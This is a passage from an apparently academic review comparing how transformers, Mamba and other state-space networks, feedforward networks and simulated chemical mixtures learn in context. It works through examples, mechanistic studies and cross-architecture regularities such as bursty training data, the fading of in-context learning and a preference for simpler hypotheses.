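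In S4, Mamba's predecessor, B and C are the same for every item. *Trained Mamba Emulates Online Gradient Descent in In-Context Linear Regression* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) concludes that S4 can't truly learn in context, because its output is a weighted sum of the items in the sequence, with weights fixed by training. If the examples pair 1 with 2 and 2 with 4, such a sum can't multiply each example's input by its output. This holds for a single S4 layer on its own. But *Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2024) puts S4 inside Mamba's usual block, which also multiplies signals together in a step called gating. On linear functions, this combination did much better than plain S4 and came fairly close to Mamba. So selection is only one way to get the multiplication the task needs.

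### One step per pair

A network that reads pairs in order could use online gradient descent, which takes a step after each pair. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a starting weight of 0, the pair (1, 2) moves the weight to 0.2. This weight predicts 0.4 for the second pair, (2, 4), so the next step is 0.1 × 3.6 × 2 = 0.72. The weight becomes 0.92, and the prediction for 3 is 2.76. A single step on both pairs together gives a prediction of 3.0, because it computes both errors with the weight at 0.

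Order can also matter. If the pairs are (1, 4) and then (2, 2), online gradient descent ends with a weight of 0.64, but in the reverse order it ends with 0.76. One step on both pairs together gives 0.8 in either order.

Jiang and colleagues prove that a single Mamba layer, trained by gradient descent on random linear functions, learns something similar. The weight that the layer applies to the query follows the rule

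$$w_t = \alpha\, w_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\,\beta\, y_t x_t$$

where β is a constant that corrects the scale. They call this a variant of online gradient descent. However, the rule never compares a prediction with an output, as ordinary online gradient descent does at every step. The difference shows if the pair (2, 4) keeps arriving. Online gradient descent settles at a weight of 2, where the error is zero. With α = 0.9 and β = 1, Mamba's rule approaches 8, which is 2 × 4. The rule works on the training task because the inputs there have a variance of 1, so the average of y × x equals the true weight. DeltaNet, another recurrent design, does include the comparison. It subtracts what its state already predicts before it writes, so its update has the form of ordinary online gradient descent.

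Jiang and colleagues emphasize that Mamba gives recent pairs more weight, while a transformer with one attention layer weights all pairs about equally. But they set Mamba's rate of forgetting themselves before training, and used the same rate for every item. At that rate, the first of 50 pairs counts about half as much as the last. In training, Mamba learned to form the products y × x, which a linear transformer also adds up. This suggests that the two mechanisms are more similar than the contrast between "online" and ordinary gradient descent implies.

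They also prove that the layer's loss (half its average squared error) is at most 3d(d + 1)/(2N) for d coefficients and N pairs. With 4 coefficients and 50 pairs, this limit is 0.6, while always guessing zero would give a loss of 2. With fewer than 15 pairs, the limit is above 2, so it doesn't guarantee that the layer does better than guessing zero. In experiments with 4 to 80 pairs, the trained layer's loss stayed below the limit.

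Other work suggests that Mamba does more than compute weighted totals. *Mamba Can Learn Low-Dimensional Targets In-Context via Test-Time Feature Learning* (2025) studies functions that depend on only one hidden combination of the inputs. It proves that a simplified Mamba can efficiently learn this combination from the examples, and finds that gating is a key reason. Its analysis assumes that forgetting is negligible, whereas Jiang and colleagues attribute most of the difference between Mamba and a transformer to forgetting.

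Zhang and Xing show that the same kind of update can also carry out Bayesian inference. They prove that a selective state-space layer with suitable weights can equal a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a hidden quantity through noisy measurements. The filter keeps a share of its old estimate and adds a share of each new measurement. If the quantity is a fixed number with a prior mean of 0, and the prior and the measurement errors both have a variance of 1, the first measurement gets a share of 1/2 and the second a share of 1/3. Measurements of 4 and 5 would then move the estimate from 0 to 2 and then to 3.

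The proof that training leads to the best possible predictor assumes a flexible enough network, unlimited training tasks and training that finds the best weights. Under these assumptions, the argument from expected loss gives much the same result for any architecture, so the theorem is only weak evidence that state-space models are especially suited to Bayesian inference.

### What a state of fixed size can hold

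A state of b bits can take at most 2ᵇ values, and there are 26ⁿ strings of n letters. A network with a 1,000-bit state therefore can't reliably copy more than 212 random letters, however well it is trained. Jelassi and colleagues, in *Repeat After Me* (2024), and Wen and colleagues (2024) established limits of this kind for copying and recall. Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz point out in *A Comparative Analysis of Attention Versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (2026) that because these limits count bits, they assume the network stores each number with finite precision.

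The limit doesn't matter for a task whose examples can be summarized without loss. To find 20 coefficients by least squares, a network needs only 230 running totals, however many pairs it sees. Twenty are for the products of each input with the output, and 210 are for the products of the inputs with each other and themselves. Recall of random pairs requires storing every pair, so the storage needed grows with their number. Thirty-two pairs of random 20-number vectors contain 1,280 numbers, and 64 pairs contain twice as many. Mamba should therefore match transformers on linear functions and fall behind on recall.

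### Where Mamba and transformers differ in behavior

Park and colleagues found this pattern. Since all of Lee and colleagues' thirteen designs had managed at least easy tasks, the interesting question was which tasks would separate the designs. For each task, Park and colleagues trained networks of about the same size from scratch, usually for 500,000 steps. Mamba and the transformer did about equally well on linear functions, but several other tasks separated them:

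- **Recall:** The prompt held 32 pairs of random vectors, and the network had to return the partner of a given vector. The transformer did this easily, while Mamba's mean squared error was above 0.1 in every setting.
- **Sparse parity:** Each input was a list of ten numbers, all 1 or −1, and the output was the product of two of them, always in the same two places within a prompt. A two-layer Mamba learned this. Transformers did no better than guessing, even with 24 layers and a million training steps.
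- **Outliers:** When a fixed dummy pair replaced 90% of the examples, Mamba was better at ignoring it. When the dummies varied, the transformer was better.

Park and colleagues suspect that Mamba's gating or its short convolution, a step that mixes the last few items before the state update, explains the result for parity. Memory can't explain it, because there are only 45 ways to choose two places out of ten, and a transformer has more than enough memory to keep a score for each. Selection isn't the explanation either, because S4 inside Mamba's block learned the task about as well as Mamba did.

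Some hybrid models alternate attention with Mamba blocks. One of these, MambaFormer, starts with a Mamba block in place of the usual positional encodings. It learned parity as quickly as Mamba and did recall almost as well as a transformer. Adding one Mamba block at the start of a transformer nearly fixed its difficulty learning parity.

The networks ranked differently on two tests that resemble language. In the first, the network had to continue strings from a randomly generated artificial language without breaking its rules. The second was GINC, the dataset with hidden concepts that Xie and colleagues designed. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

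| Network | Artificial languages, 15 training passes | Artificial languages, 120 passes | GINC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 51.0 | 73.5 | 96.4 |
| Mamba | 69.4 | 87.8 | 87.1 |
| Transformer | 92.6 | 98.9 | 84.2 |
| MambaFormer | 99.8 | 99.8 | 79.6 |
| Hybrid without the first Mamba block | 99.9 | 99.9 | 85.0 |

The LSTM was worst on the artificial languages and best on GINC, so neither test alone is enough to judge how well a design learns in context. The hybrids did extremely well on the artificial languages but had no advantage on GINC. The gap between Mamba and the transformer shrank with more training, so part of it was a difference in how quickly they learned. All these networks were small, and Park and colleagues caution that large language models might compare differently.

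Some open-weight language models are hybrids that combine attention with recurrent layers. AI21's Jamba (2024) uses Mamba layers, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next (2025) uses a gated form of DeltaNet. If such a model learns a task in context, researchers can conclude little about attention or recurrence until they find out which layers the learning depends on.

### Three operations and which design does each better

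Arda and colleagues try to explain such differences by dividing in-context prediction into three operations. Evidence assembly joins each output with the input that produced it, giving 1 × 2 and 2 × 4 in the numerical prompt. Belief maintenance combines these products into an estimate of the coefficients. Addressing finds the input to which the estimate now applies, here the 3. Assembly and addressing are trivial in the numerical prompt, so they designed tasks that make both difficult.

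The performance measure is regret, which is a network's total squared error over T steps minus that of the best possible predictor. The average excess error per step shrinks toward zero if regret grows like √T, but not if it grows in proportion to T.

**Belief maintenance.** The simplest networks of each type, with one layer of linear attention or one recurrent layer without selection, can weight a product only by how long ago it arrived. The best attention layer gives equal weight to everything in a window of recent items, while the best recurrent layer lets the weights decay gradually. Suppose there is one coefficient, T is 10,000, and the coefficient, inputs and errors each have a variance of 1. By the researchers' formulas, the best window is 300 items long and gives a regret of about 200. The recurrent layer should keep about 99.4% of its state at each step, which gives a regret of about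 173, the lowest possible when weights depend only on how long ago an item arrived.

Forgetting helps even though the coefficient never changes, because these weights can't adjust as the prompt gets longer. A long window averages out more noise, but it gives each product a small weight, so the estimate is much too small until the window fills up. Networks with more layers or normalization can avoid this problem.

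Still, the two designs kept the same tendencies in more realistic versions. Arda and colleagues trained single layers of a modern transformer and of Mamba-2, a later version of Mamba, on two tasks. On the task where equal weighting was best, Mamba-2 had 1.9 times the transformer's regret. On the task where decaying weighting was best, the transformer had 4.3 times Mamba-2's regret. Starting each network from parameters that favored the other design's pattern removed most of both gaps. So the designs differ much more in what they learn easily than in what they can represent.

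**Evidence assembly.** In the next task, each output arrived K steps after its input. A one-layer recurrent network can combine the two using a convolution that covers K + 1 items, then add their product to its state. Attention needs two layers and a window that grows with √T, so it uses more memory. The researchers tested this by having networks predict rewards that arrived 16 steps late. Until their convolution covered 17 items, one-layer Mamba-2 networks performed about as well as a predictor that ignores the history. Among the networks that did well, the transformer that used the least memory needed 5.2 times as much as the Mamba-2 network that used the least.

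**Addressing.** In the last task, every item carried one of R keys, and the next output depended on the most recent input with the same key. Standard softmax attention is good at this because it exponentiates the scores. Suppose the right key scores 1 and 127 others score at most 1/3. Multiplying all the scores by 15 before exponentiating gives the right key more than 99% of the attention. Without the exponentials, many small scores can together outweigh the right one. Addressing has to select one particular input, so occasional mismatches do more harm than in evidence assembly, where they average out.

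Arda and colleagues prove that softmax attention can do this with a width (the size of its internal vectors) that grows only with log R. A recurrent network with selection in its first layer needs a width of at least about R/log R. In their experiments, as R rose from 8 to 128, the smallest transformer that did well always had a width between 10 and 24, while the width Mamba-2 needed grew rapidly.

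| Operation | Better design | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Belief maintenance | State-space model | Gradual decay works better than a fixed window |
| Evidence assembly at a fixed delay | State-space model | A convolution needs less memory |
| Addressing by content | Softmax transformer | The required width grows much more slowly |

This is probably the best available explanation of why neither design always wins. However, it is mostly about what networks with ideal weights could do, and the limit on selective recurrent networks covers selection only in the first layer. It also shows that attention isn't a single category, so knowing only that a network "has attention" isn't enough to predict the result. With a fixed number of layers, linear attention can't address a growing number of keys however wide it is, but a wide enough selective recurrent network can.

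### Induction without attention heads

Mamba has no attention heads, but it could still do what an induction head does: store each item with its predecessor and later look up what followed the current item. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, looked for this in small networks trained on prompts such as "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", where the answer is 3. Letters are keys and digits are values. The researchers used the following test:

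1. Replace the relevant key (the first C) with another, so that the network can't find the answer.
2. Between the first and second layers, restore the original internal vector at one position.
3. Check whether the right answer comes back.

If the network uses two-layer induction, the vector for 3 already contains information about C after the first layer, so restoring that vector should be enough. The table shows the probability of the right answer for the widest networks tested, with 32 pairs in the prompt. The Based architecture alternates short convolutions with linear attention.

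| Network | Original prompt | Key replaced | Restored at the value | Restored at the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100% | 4.8% | 100% | 4.3% |
| Based | 98.5% | 7.4% | 98.5% | 7.1% |
| Mamba | 90.3% | 4.9% | 5.4% | 90.3% |
| DeltaNet | 84.8% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 84.7% |

The transformer and Based stored the key at the value. In Mamba and DeltaNet, the first layer had already moved the answer to the query, so these two seemed to work differently. Based and Mamba had similar scores, so the scores alone would not have shown this difference. Based's success with linear attention doesn't contradict Arda and colleagues, whose theorem concerns a growing number of keys.

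Arora and colleagues then examined Mamba's first layer and found that its short convolution moves information about the key to a later position, while the recurrent state does the lookup. When they shortened the convolution to a single item, Mamba could no longer learn the task. They conclude that Mamba performs induction within a single layer. The result resembles one from Olsson and colleagues, whose one-layer transformers improved once each key could include the previous item's key.

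One odd difference is that in nine of the ten Mamba networks that could do the task, the convolution moved the key past its value to the next key. In the example, information about the first C ended up at F. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, had found the same thing in a Mamba model with 130 million weights trained on ordinary text. For a sequence A B … A, they replaced the information flowing along particular paths and measured how this affected the prediction of B. The state in layer 17 of 24 mattered most, and the information about A and B entered it one position after B. They call this pattern "off by one" and don't know why it forms. It appeared in both kinds of training, so it is probably due to Mamba's design.

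Wang and colleagues conclude that Mamba and transformers use the same induction algorithm, though they describe the match as qualitative. They seem right at the level of "store the pair, then look it up", and both networks should tend to make the "Mrs Potter" mistake. But a transformer keeps its stored pairs separate, while Mamba puts them all into one fixed-size state. Someone who had studied only transformers would have no reason to expect Mamba's accuracy to fall as the number of pairs grows.

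Mamba can implement induction in two ways, one of which transformers also use. Arora and colleagues also tested a task in which related items could be several places apart, as in "The chicken was eaten by", where an earlier sentence determines who ate it. Mamba could learn this task without its convolution, and it then used two layers, storing the key at the value's position as a transformer does. The widest Mamba without convolution gave the right answer a probability of 93.4%, slightly more than Based's 92.2%.

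Wang and colleagues also compared what the models represent. They applied sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal vectors into simpler features, to Mamba and Pythia, a transformer of similar size trained on the same text. For each Pythia feature, they found the Mamba feature that was most often active on the same words. The average correlation between matched features was 0.74, compared with 0.76 between two Pythia models with different random seeds, so changing the architecture seemed to make little additional difference.

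This comparison is weaker because the closest matches were mostly simple features, such as ones that respond to a single word or punctuation mark. Mamba also has twice as many layers as Pythia, which gave each Pythia feature twice as many possible matches. Models trained on the same text may also need similar features whatever method they use to learn from examples.

### Feedforward networks and chemical mixtures

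Tong and Pehlevan found that with enough training computation, feedforward networks predicted linear functions about as well as transformers did, relative to the best possible predictions. But when the functions had eight coefficients, plain feedforward networks failed to learn in context at all from prompts with more than 26 examples, while a transformer stayed near the optimum. An MLP-Mixer, which alternates between mixing information across positions and processing it within them, didn't have this problem.

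A plain feedforward network has separate weights for every position, so what it learns about the third example doesn't automatically apply to the thirtieth. This may be why long prompts are harder for it. But these networks had no trouble with long prompts when classifying items by finding a matching example. They also did better than transformers on some puzzles that psychologists use to test reasoning about relations, such as finding the odd one out. Liu and colleagues prove that feedforward networks can learn classification at close to the best possible rate. Their analysis covers what happens as the number of training tasks grows while the number of examples stays fixed, so it doesn't conflict with the failure on long prompts.

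Tong and Pehlevan compared performance and did not identify an internal method, so their result can't show whether feedforward networks use a different realizer.

The mechanism is clearer in Floyd and colleagues' simulated chemical mixtures, which match the query to an example. Every number in the prompt affects every reaction, so the mixture responds to the prompt as a whole. In the smallest mixture, a substance A turns into B and back. At rest, the share of A is

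$$\frac{e^{a\cdot z}}{e^{a\cdot z}+e^{b\cdot z}}$$

where z lists the two examples and the query, and training sets the vectors a and b. This is the same arithmetic that attention uses to compute shares, but each score compares the whole prompt with a stored pattern.

A mixture needs more than two patterns to identify which example the query matches. Suppose the examples are 1 and −1, in either order, and the query repeats one of them. The possible prompts are (1, −1, 1) and (−1, 1, −1), where the query matches the first example, and (1, −1, −1) and (−1, 1, 1), where it matches the second. A mixture with one pattern per prompt can give the right answer, since each prompt has a dot product of 3 with its own pattern and at most 1 with the others. With only two patterns, accuracy stayed near 50%. It rose when the researchers used only prompts whose query matched the larger example, but the mixture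 can then find the answer by comparing the two examples, without using the query, so this is hardly in-context learning.

Mixtures of three substances have more patterns available and solved the full problem. Larger mixtures reached nearly 100% accuracy on types of item absent from training. As a rough rule, a mixture needed at least as many substances as the prompt had examples.

Mamba and a mixture should both fail when there are too many examples to choose from, but for different reasons. Mamba can run out of room in its state for what it has read. The mixture stores nothing as it reads, but its number of substances limits how many separate outputs it has to indicate which example matched. Predicting when either will fail requires knowing its mechanism.

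### Is everything an associative memory?

Behrouz and colleagues claim to explain in-context learning in the same way for every architecture. They define an associative memory as anything that maps a set of keys K to a set of values V, where the best mapping M* minimizes some objective L:

$$M^{*} = \arg\min_{M} L(M(K);\, V)$$

On this view, each architecture is a choice of an objective and a method for reducing it. This works well for some recurrent designs. If the objective rewards a large product between the memory's output for a key and the value, one gradient step per item gives linear attention, which adds each new key-value product to a running total. If the objective is squared error, the same procedure gives DeltaNet's update. For the numerical prompt with a learning rate of 0.1, the first objective gives a weight of 1.0 and the second gives 0.92. The framework therefore captures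 a real difference between the two designs and predicts what each will do.

The claim about every architecture is much weaker. Behrouz and colleagues allow keys and values to be any events, including the errors a network makes during training, so nearly everything that turns inputs into outputs counts as an associative memory. A transformer and Mamba both fit this definition, so it doesn't help predict that only one of them will have trouble recalling 32 random vectors. That prediction comes from the size of the state, which the definition doesn't mention.

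Tong and Pehlevan's feedforward networks are also an awkward case for Behrouz and colleagues, who attribute in-context learning to nested levels that update at different rates. In a transformer, they say, attention updates constantly while the feedforward layers don't update after training. A network with only feedforward layers would then have no level that updates as it reads the prompt, yet it learns in context. Its internal vectors do differ between prompts, but this is true of any network that responds to its input, including one that has learned nothing from the examples.

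## Which regularities hold across in-context learners

"Associative memory" is too broad a category to predict much, but narrower generalizations might hold across architectures. Researchers have studied five the most: in-context learning needs varied or bursty training data, it can fade with further training, error falls along a characteristic curve as the number of examples grows, in-context learners prefer simple hypotheses, and they can handle tasks outside their training range. Most of the evidence for all five comes from transformers. Kim would ask whether that evidence supports conclusions about other architectures, since a large collection of green jadeite is no guide to the color of nephrite, the other mineral called jade.

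### Bursty and varied training data

Chan and colleagues trained networks on sequences of eight labeled characters followed by a query character. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so a network could memorize the labels. In a "bursty" sequence, the query character also appeared three times among the eight examples, so the network could copy its label from those examples. In the other sequences, the characters were random.

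Transformers learned in context only if training included both bursty sequences and many different characters. In-context learning improved as the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600, and again when rotated and flipped copies brought it to 12,800. More varied drawings of each character also helped, which surprised the researchers because variation makes the task harder. But the variation hindered memorizing more than in-context learning.

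Chan and colleagues tried many training settings, but recurrent networks of the same size never beat chance on this data. Lee and colleagues then repeated the test on their thirteen designs, with about 1,500 training runs. On average, the recurrent networks again memorized the labels. But the best runs of all three recurrent designs learned in context when at least 90% of the sequences were bursty, and one design did so with 50%. Lee and colleagues attributed this to lucky settings. In-context learning is therefore hard to produce in recurrent networks with this data, but not impossible.

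None of the thirteen designs learned in context without bursty sequences. They probably don't all use the same mechanism, given what other researchers have found inside Mamba and LSTMs, so this regularity seems to hold across mechanisms. It is also unsurprising, because without bursty sequences the query's character is rarely among the examples, so using the examples would hardly reduce the training loss.

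The effect of variety in the training tasks is more informative. Tong and Pehlevan trained plain feedforward networks, MLP-Mixers and transformers on linear functions whose coefficients came from a fixed list of sets. With a short list, all three designs predicted as if averaging over the sets they had memorized, but with a longer list they switched to ridge regression, which also works for new coefficients. The same shift occurred when the networks classified items. Plain feedforward networks can't be using attention for this, though their mechanism is unknown. They also needed somewhat more variety than transformers before they shifted.

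More varied training tasks can also hurt performance. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) studies training distributions with heavier tails, in which extreme tasks are more common. According to its theory, heavier tails help a network select the right task, especially when the test tasks differ from those in training, but make it generalize worse when training data are limited.

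### Fading with further training

Chan and colleagues stopped training after 500,000 steps. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, continued the same experiment for up to 50 million. In-context learning peaked and then disappeared while the training loss kept falling, even though every training sequence was bursty and the network could have solved the whole task from context. In-context learning also rose and then disappeared in transformers of different depths, and when word vectors from a language model replaced the drawings. It declined more slowly when training used more characters. L2 regularization, which penalizes large weights, seemed to prevent the decline.

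In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) studied what replaces in-context learning in a two-layer transformer. For example, if character X always had the label 24 in training and Y always had 25, they swapped the two labels in the prompt and asked for the label of X. Early in training, the network answered 25, as an in-context learner should, but later it answered 24. By then it had learned to use its weights to choose among the labels in the prompt. It hadn't simply memorized the labels, because it did little better than chance when the right label was missing from the prompt.

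The old and new strategies both use second-layer heads that find a label in the prompt and copy it. The first-layer heads switch from attending to the previous item to attending to their own position. When the researchers replaced the second layer in saved versions of the network with the one from the end of training, all but the very earliest versions behaved almost as before. The researchers argue that in-context learning emerges only because it can use second-layer heads that are also forming for the slower strategy. They call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition".

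In-context learning can fade in other ways. In Gibson and colleagues' networks, a circuit that recognizes stored chains replaced the induction head, and Wurgaft and colleagues saw similar changes on three kinds of task. A comparable change occurs in language models after further training on particular facts. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* describes a prompt that contained "Cxx1h lives in Kjheergg" and asked where Cxx1h lives. The original model gave Kjheergg a probability close to 100%. After further training, that fell to 16% and another city received 64%, though the model still used the prompt to answer some similar questions.

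All of these networks are transformers or language models, and in-context learning does not always fade in transformers. It persisted in the two-layer network when the query was identical to one of the example drawings, rather than another drawing of the same character. So the evidence supports only the claim that in-context learning can fade, and leaves open whether this happens in recurrent or feedforward networks.

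### Error and the number of examples

For some tasks, one can calculate how fast error should fall. Suppose a linear function has d coefficients drawn from the same bell curve, the inputs vary equally in all directions and there is no noise. Then n examples determine the function in n directions and reveal nothing about the rest. On a scale where guessing zero gives an error of 1, the lowest possible average error is

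$$1 - \frac{n}{d} \quad \text{for } n \le d$$

With 20 coefficients, this is 0.5 after 10 examples and 0 after 20. Any system that predicts almost as well as possible has to follow this line, whatever its mechanism.

In Lee and colleagues' hardest version of this task, two transformers, Mamba and a recurrent design called RetNet matched ridge regression after 31 examples, about the most they had seen in training. With longer prompts, their errors rose quickly. RetNet's rose least, and two older recurrent designs, the GRU and the LSTM, became competitive. Additional examples can't hurt an ideal learner, so the rise must come from the networks. One transformer had a separate learned code for each position and had never trained on the later positions. The other encoded positions differently, and Lee and colleagues hadn't expected it to fail.

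Language models don't all follow the same curve as they get more examples. *MatheMagic* (2025) gave models up to 512 examples of arithmetic with altered rules. GPT-5 improved steadily until about 32 examples and then leveled off, while two small Qwen models learned nothing from the examples. In *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026), a test of reasoning about dates and times, going from four to eight examples raised Phi-4's accuracy from 41.0% to 46.4%, but Mistral's went from 36.0% to 35.8%. The curve from Bayesian scaling laws fits language models no better than other proposed curves.

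The order of the examples also matters more than it should when they are independent. *Order Matters* (2025) found that choosing different examples affected language models' performance only about 14% more than reordering the same ones. Larger models were usually a little more stable. More examples usually seem to help most in-context learners, but this is close to the definition of an in-context learner. Error follows the best possible curve only for some well-trained small networks on prompts of familiar length.

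### A preference for simpler hypotheses

Several hypotheses often fit the examples equally well. Suppose a function has two inputs, and the only example is (1, 1) → 2. The output could be twice the first input or the sum of both. For the query (3, 0), the first rule gives 6 and the second gives 3.

Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, trained transformers on a mixture of simple linear functions, in which only the first half of the inputs affected the output, and complex ones, in which all of them could. When there were 10 or 20 inputs and so few examples that both kinds of function fit them perfectly, the transformer's predictions were closer to those of the simple kind.

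A transformer trained on Markov chains showed the same preference for simpler rules. In some training sequences, each letter depended only on the letter before it, and in others on the previous three. The transformer used one letter when that was enough and three when it wasn't. It could have used three every time, because a three-letter rule can imitate any one-letter rule.

Bayesian inference accounts for this without a separate rule in favor of simplicity. Consider a coin that is either fair or has an unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely. The second hypothesis is more flexible because it includes a fair coin as a special case. The probabilities of one particular sequence of ten flips are:

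| Heads in ten flips | Fair coin | Unknown bias |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1/1,024 | 1/2,772 |
| 9 | 1/1,024 | 1/110 |

After five heads in ten flips, the fair coin is 2.7 times as well supported as the flexible hypothesis, because the flexible hypothesis spreads its probability over many biases that fit badly. After nine heads, the flexible hypothesis is 9.3 times as well supported as the fair coin. For Markov chains, Deora and colleagues derive a similar penalty that grows with the number of probabilities a rule specifies. With three possible letters, a rule based on the previous letter has 6 free probabilities, and a rule based on the previous three letters has 54.

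*In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues, 2024) connects the preference to data compression. A predictor that gives the next item a probability of p can encode it in −log₂ p bits. For five heads in ten flips, encoding the flips one at a time takes 10 bits with the fair coin and 11.4 with the unknown bias. The extra 1.4 bits come from having to learn the bias along the way. Training on next-item prediction reduces this kind of total code length, so it reduces both the errors and the complexity of whatever the network infers from the context.

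The preference depends on the training data. Transformers trained only on the complex kind of chain or function did not switch to the simple kind when it was sufficient. A network trained on one-letter and three-letter rules had trouble with two-letter rules. It didn't use the one-letter rule, but it didn't clearly settle on the two-letter or three-letter rule either.

There is some evidence that the preference holds across mechanisms. Deora and colleagues note that researchers have explained the two tasks differently, with gradient descent for linear functions and statistical induction heads for Markov chains. LSTMs also showed the preference, but more weakly, and they had to be much larger to choose the right kind of chain reliably. GPT-4 also tended to follow the simpler rule when its examples fit both "copy the first digit" and "take the majority of three digits". That test used only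 50 prompts per setting, and copying may just be more familiar to GPT-4 than taking a majority.

### Tasks outside the training range

Lampinen and colleagues point out that whether a model can learn a new task in context depends on how that task relates to its training tasks. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) measured this relation as an angle. Each task was a vector of ten coefficients with length 1, which is a point on a sphere in ten dimensions. They trained a transformer only on tasks within a certain angle of a fixed point on the sphere. An angle of 180° covers the whole sphere.

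With angles below about 120°, the transformer did well on new tasks inside its training region and worse outside it. Above 120°, it did about equally well everywhere. With noisy outputs, the change came at about 135°. Similar transitions occurred with nonlinear functions. When the researchers also limited the number of training tasks, some networks only memorized, some generalized within their training region, and some generalized to the whole sphere.

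The networks in the third group did better outside their region than the Bayesian predictor for that region could. With enough examples, this predictor converges to the nearest task inside the region. If the region extends 120° from the center, the nearest task to one at 175° is 55° away. Predicting with that nearest task gives a squared error of about 0.85, compared with 1 for guessing zero.

The transformer generalized to tasks far from any it had trained on, but only after training on nearly the whole range of tasks. Most of a sphere in ten dimensions lies near its equator, so a region of 120° covers about 94% of the sphere, and one of 135° covers more than 99%.

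New coefficients are also a smaller change than a new type of function. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, found that transformers struggled with unfamiliar types and behaved as if they had fitted a familiar type of function to the examples. If a network trained only on functions of the form y = wx did this with the points (1, 1) and (2, 4) from y = x², it would fit a line with a slope of 1.8 and answer 5.4 instead of 9 for the query 3.

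Such tests are hard to run on language models, whose training tasks are unknown. In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, de Wynter (2025) argues that in-context learning fits a mathematical definition of learning, roughly that a learner with enough examples will probably make few errors. To see how well it works in practice, de Wynter tested four language models on nine families of tasks with up to 100 examples. Accuracy generally rose with more examples. Some tests moved the data progressively further from the original distribution, which shows how well a model handles a change but not whether the task was absent from its training.

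Another approach is to give familiar symbols an unusual meaning. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) gave Qwen3-235B examples of addition written with a multiplication sign instead of a plus sign. Each additional example changed the model's predictions less, as expected if it was working out that the sign meant addition. When the wrong sign varied from one example to the next, the predictions kept making large jumps even after many examples. The outputs in the examples were always sums, so the model could have solved the task by ignoring the signs.

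### What carried over

In the table, "untested" means that none of the studies behind these five generalizations ran the test.

| Generalization | Transformers | Recurrent and state-space networks | Feedforward networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs bursty sequences | Held | Held | Untested |
| Needs many tasks or classes | Held | Untested | Held |
| Can fade with more training | Held | Untested | Untested |
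| Error follows the best possible curve | Held for familiar prompt lengths | Held for Mamba and RetNet at familiar lengths | Held for short prompts, failed for long ones |
| Prefers simpler hypotheses | Held if training included simple tasks | Weaker in LSTMs | Untested |
| Extends to new tasks outside the training range | Held for new coefficients after broad training, often failed for new types of function | Untested | Untested on these tasks |

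None of these studies included a chemical mixture. Even where a generalization held across different network designs, researchers often compared only the networks' performance, so it isn't always clear that their mechanisms differed.

### Training as a force of convergence

Training rewards low loss, regardless of how a network achieves it. By the log-loss argument, networks with close to the lowest possible loss must make similar predictions on inputs like those in training, even if their mechanisms differ. They may disagree on other inputs. This fits both Block's expectation that learning makes different systems behave alike and Rosenberg's expectation that selection lets their mechanisms vary.

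Some of the evidence fits this explanation well. Four of Lee and colleagues' designs agreed with ridge regression on prompts of familiar length but failed to different degrees on longer ones. Tong and Pehlevan's three designs all came close to the best possible error on linear functions. When one of their odd-one-out puzzles placed the odd item further from the others than in training, feedforward networks became more confident as the distance grew, but transformers did not. The explanation also allows a network to differ from the others if it can't get close to the lowest loss, as with Fu and colleagues' LSTM, which fitted recent examples best.

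But low loss can't be the whole explanation. Raventós and colleagues' transformers came to generalize even though memorizing the training tasks would have given a lower loss. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, in-context learning appeared first and then gave way to a strategy with a lower loss. Wurgaft and colleagues' trade-off between loss and complexity covers both cases. Their formula for the odds of the memorizing predictor (M) against the generalizing one (G) is

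$$\log \frac{P(M)}{P(G)} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \left(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta}\right)\ln 2$$

Here N is the amount of training, and ΔL is how much lower the memorizing predictor's loss is. K is a predictor's complexity, which the researchers estimate by compressing the code and data needed to run it. The three fitted parameters are α, β and γ. The second term is a penalty for complexity, which dominates early in training. The switch to memorizing comes when the two terms are equal, at

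$$N^{*} = \left[\frac{\left(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta}\right)\ln 2}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

If α is 0.5, doubling the complexity term or halving ΔL makes the generalizing period four times as long. More training tasks raise the complexity term and lower ΔL, so they lengthen this period. The fitted formula accounted for 97% of the variation in the transformers' predictions on linear functions. It did about as well when the task was to guess the next ball from an urn, and its predictions agreed with the networks' on 92% of classification problems.

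The same reasoning can explain several other results. L2 regularization penalizes complicated solutions, so it should help in-context learning last. When the query is the same drawing as one of the examples, matching them is easy and leaves little error for other strategies to remove, so ΔL is close to zero and the model may never switch. In Goddard and colleagues' experiment, knowing that tasks come from a 120° region rules out only 6% of the sphere. That knowledge would barely improve predictions, so training should favor a simple method that works everywhere. These explanations are after the fact, and nobody has fitted the formula to those experiments.

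Wurgaft and colleagues tested only transformers, and the penalty varied even among those. It was smaller in transformers with wider feedforward layers, so they memorized more. If the penalty also depends on architecture, that could explain why Tong and Pehlevan's feedforward networks needed more variety than transformers before they generalized. But the formula can't predict how much more until someone fits the penalty to feedforward networks.

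Gibson and colleagues' interventions are harder for this account to explain. Slowing the formation of the induction head raised the number of tasks needed for generalization without changing either predictor's loss or complexity. The order in which circuits form evidently matters too, and that order depends on the mechanism. The shared heads in the two-layer transformer also depend on the mechanism, since other designs may not have them. So loss and complexity may explain why different systems change in the same direction, but not when each one changes.

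### Whether the laws are about in-context learning

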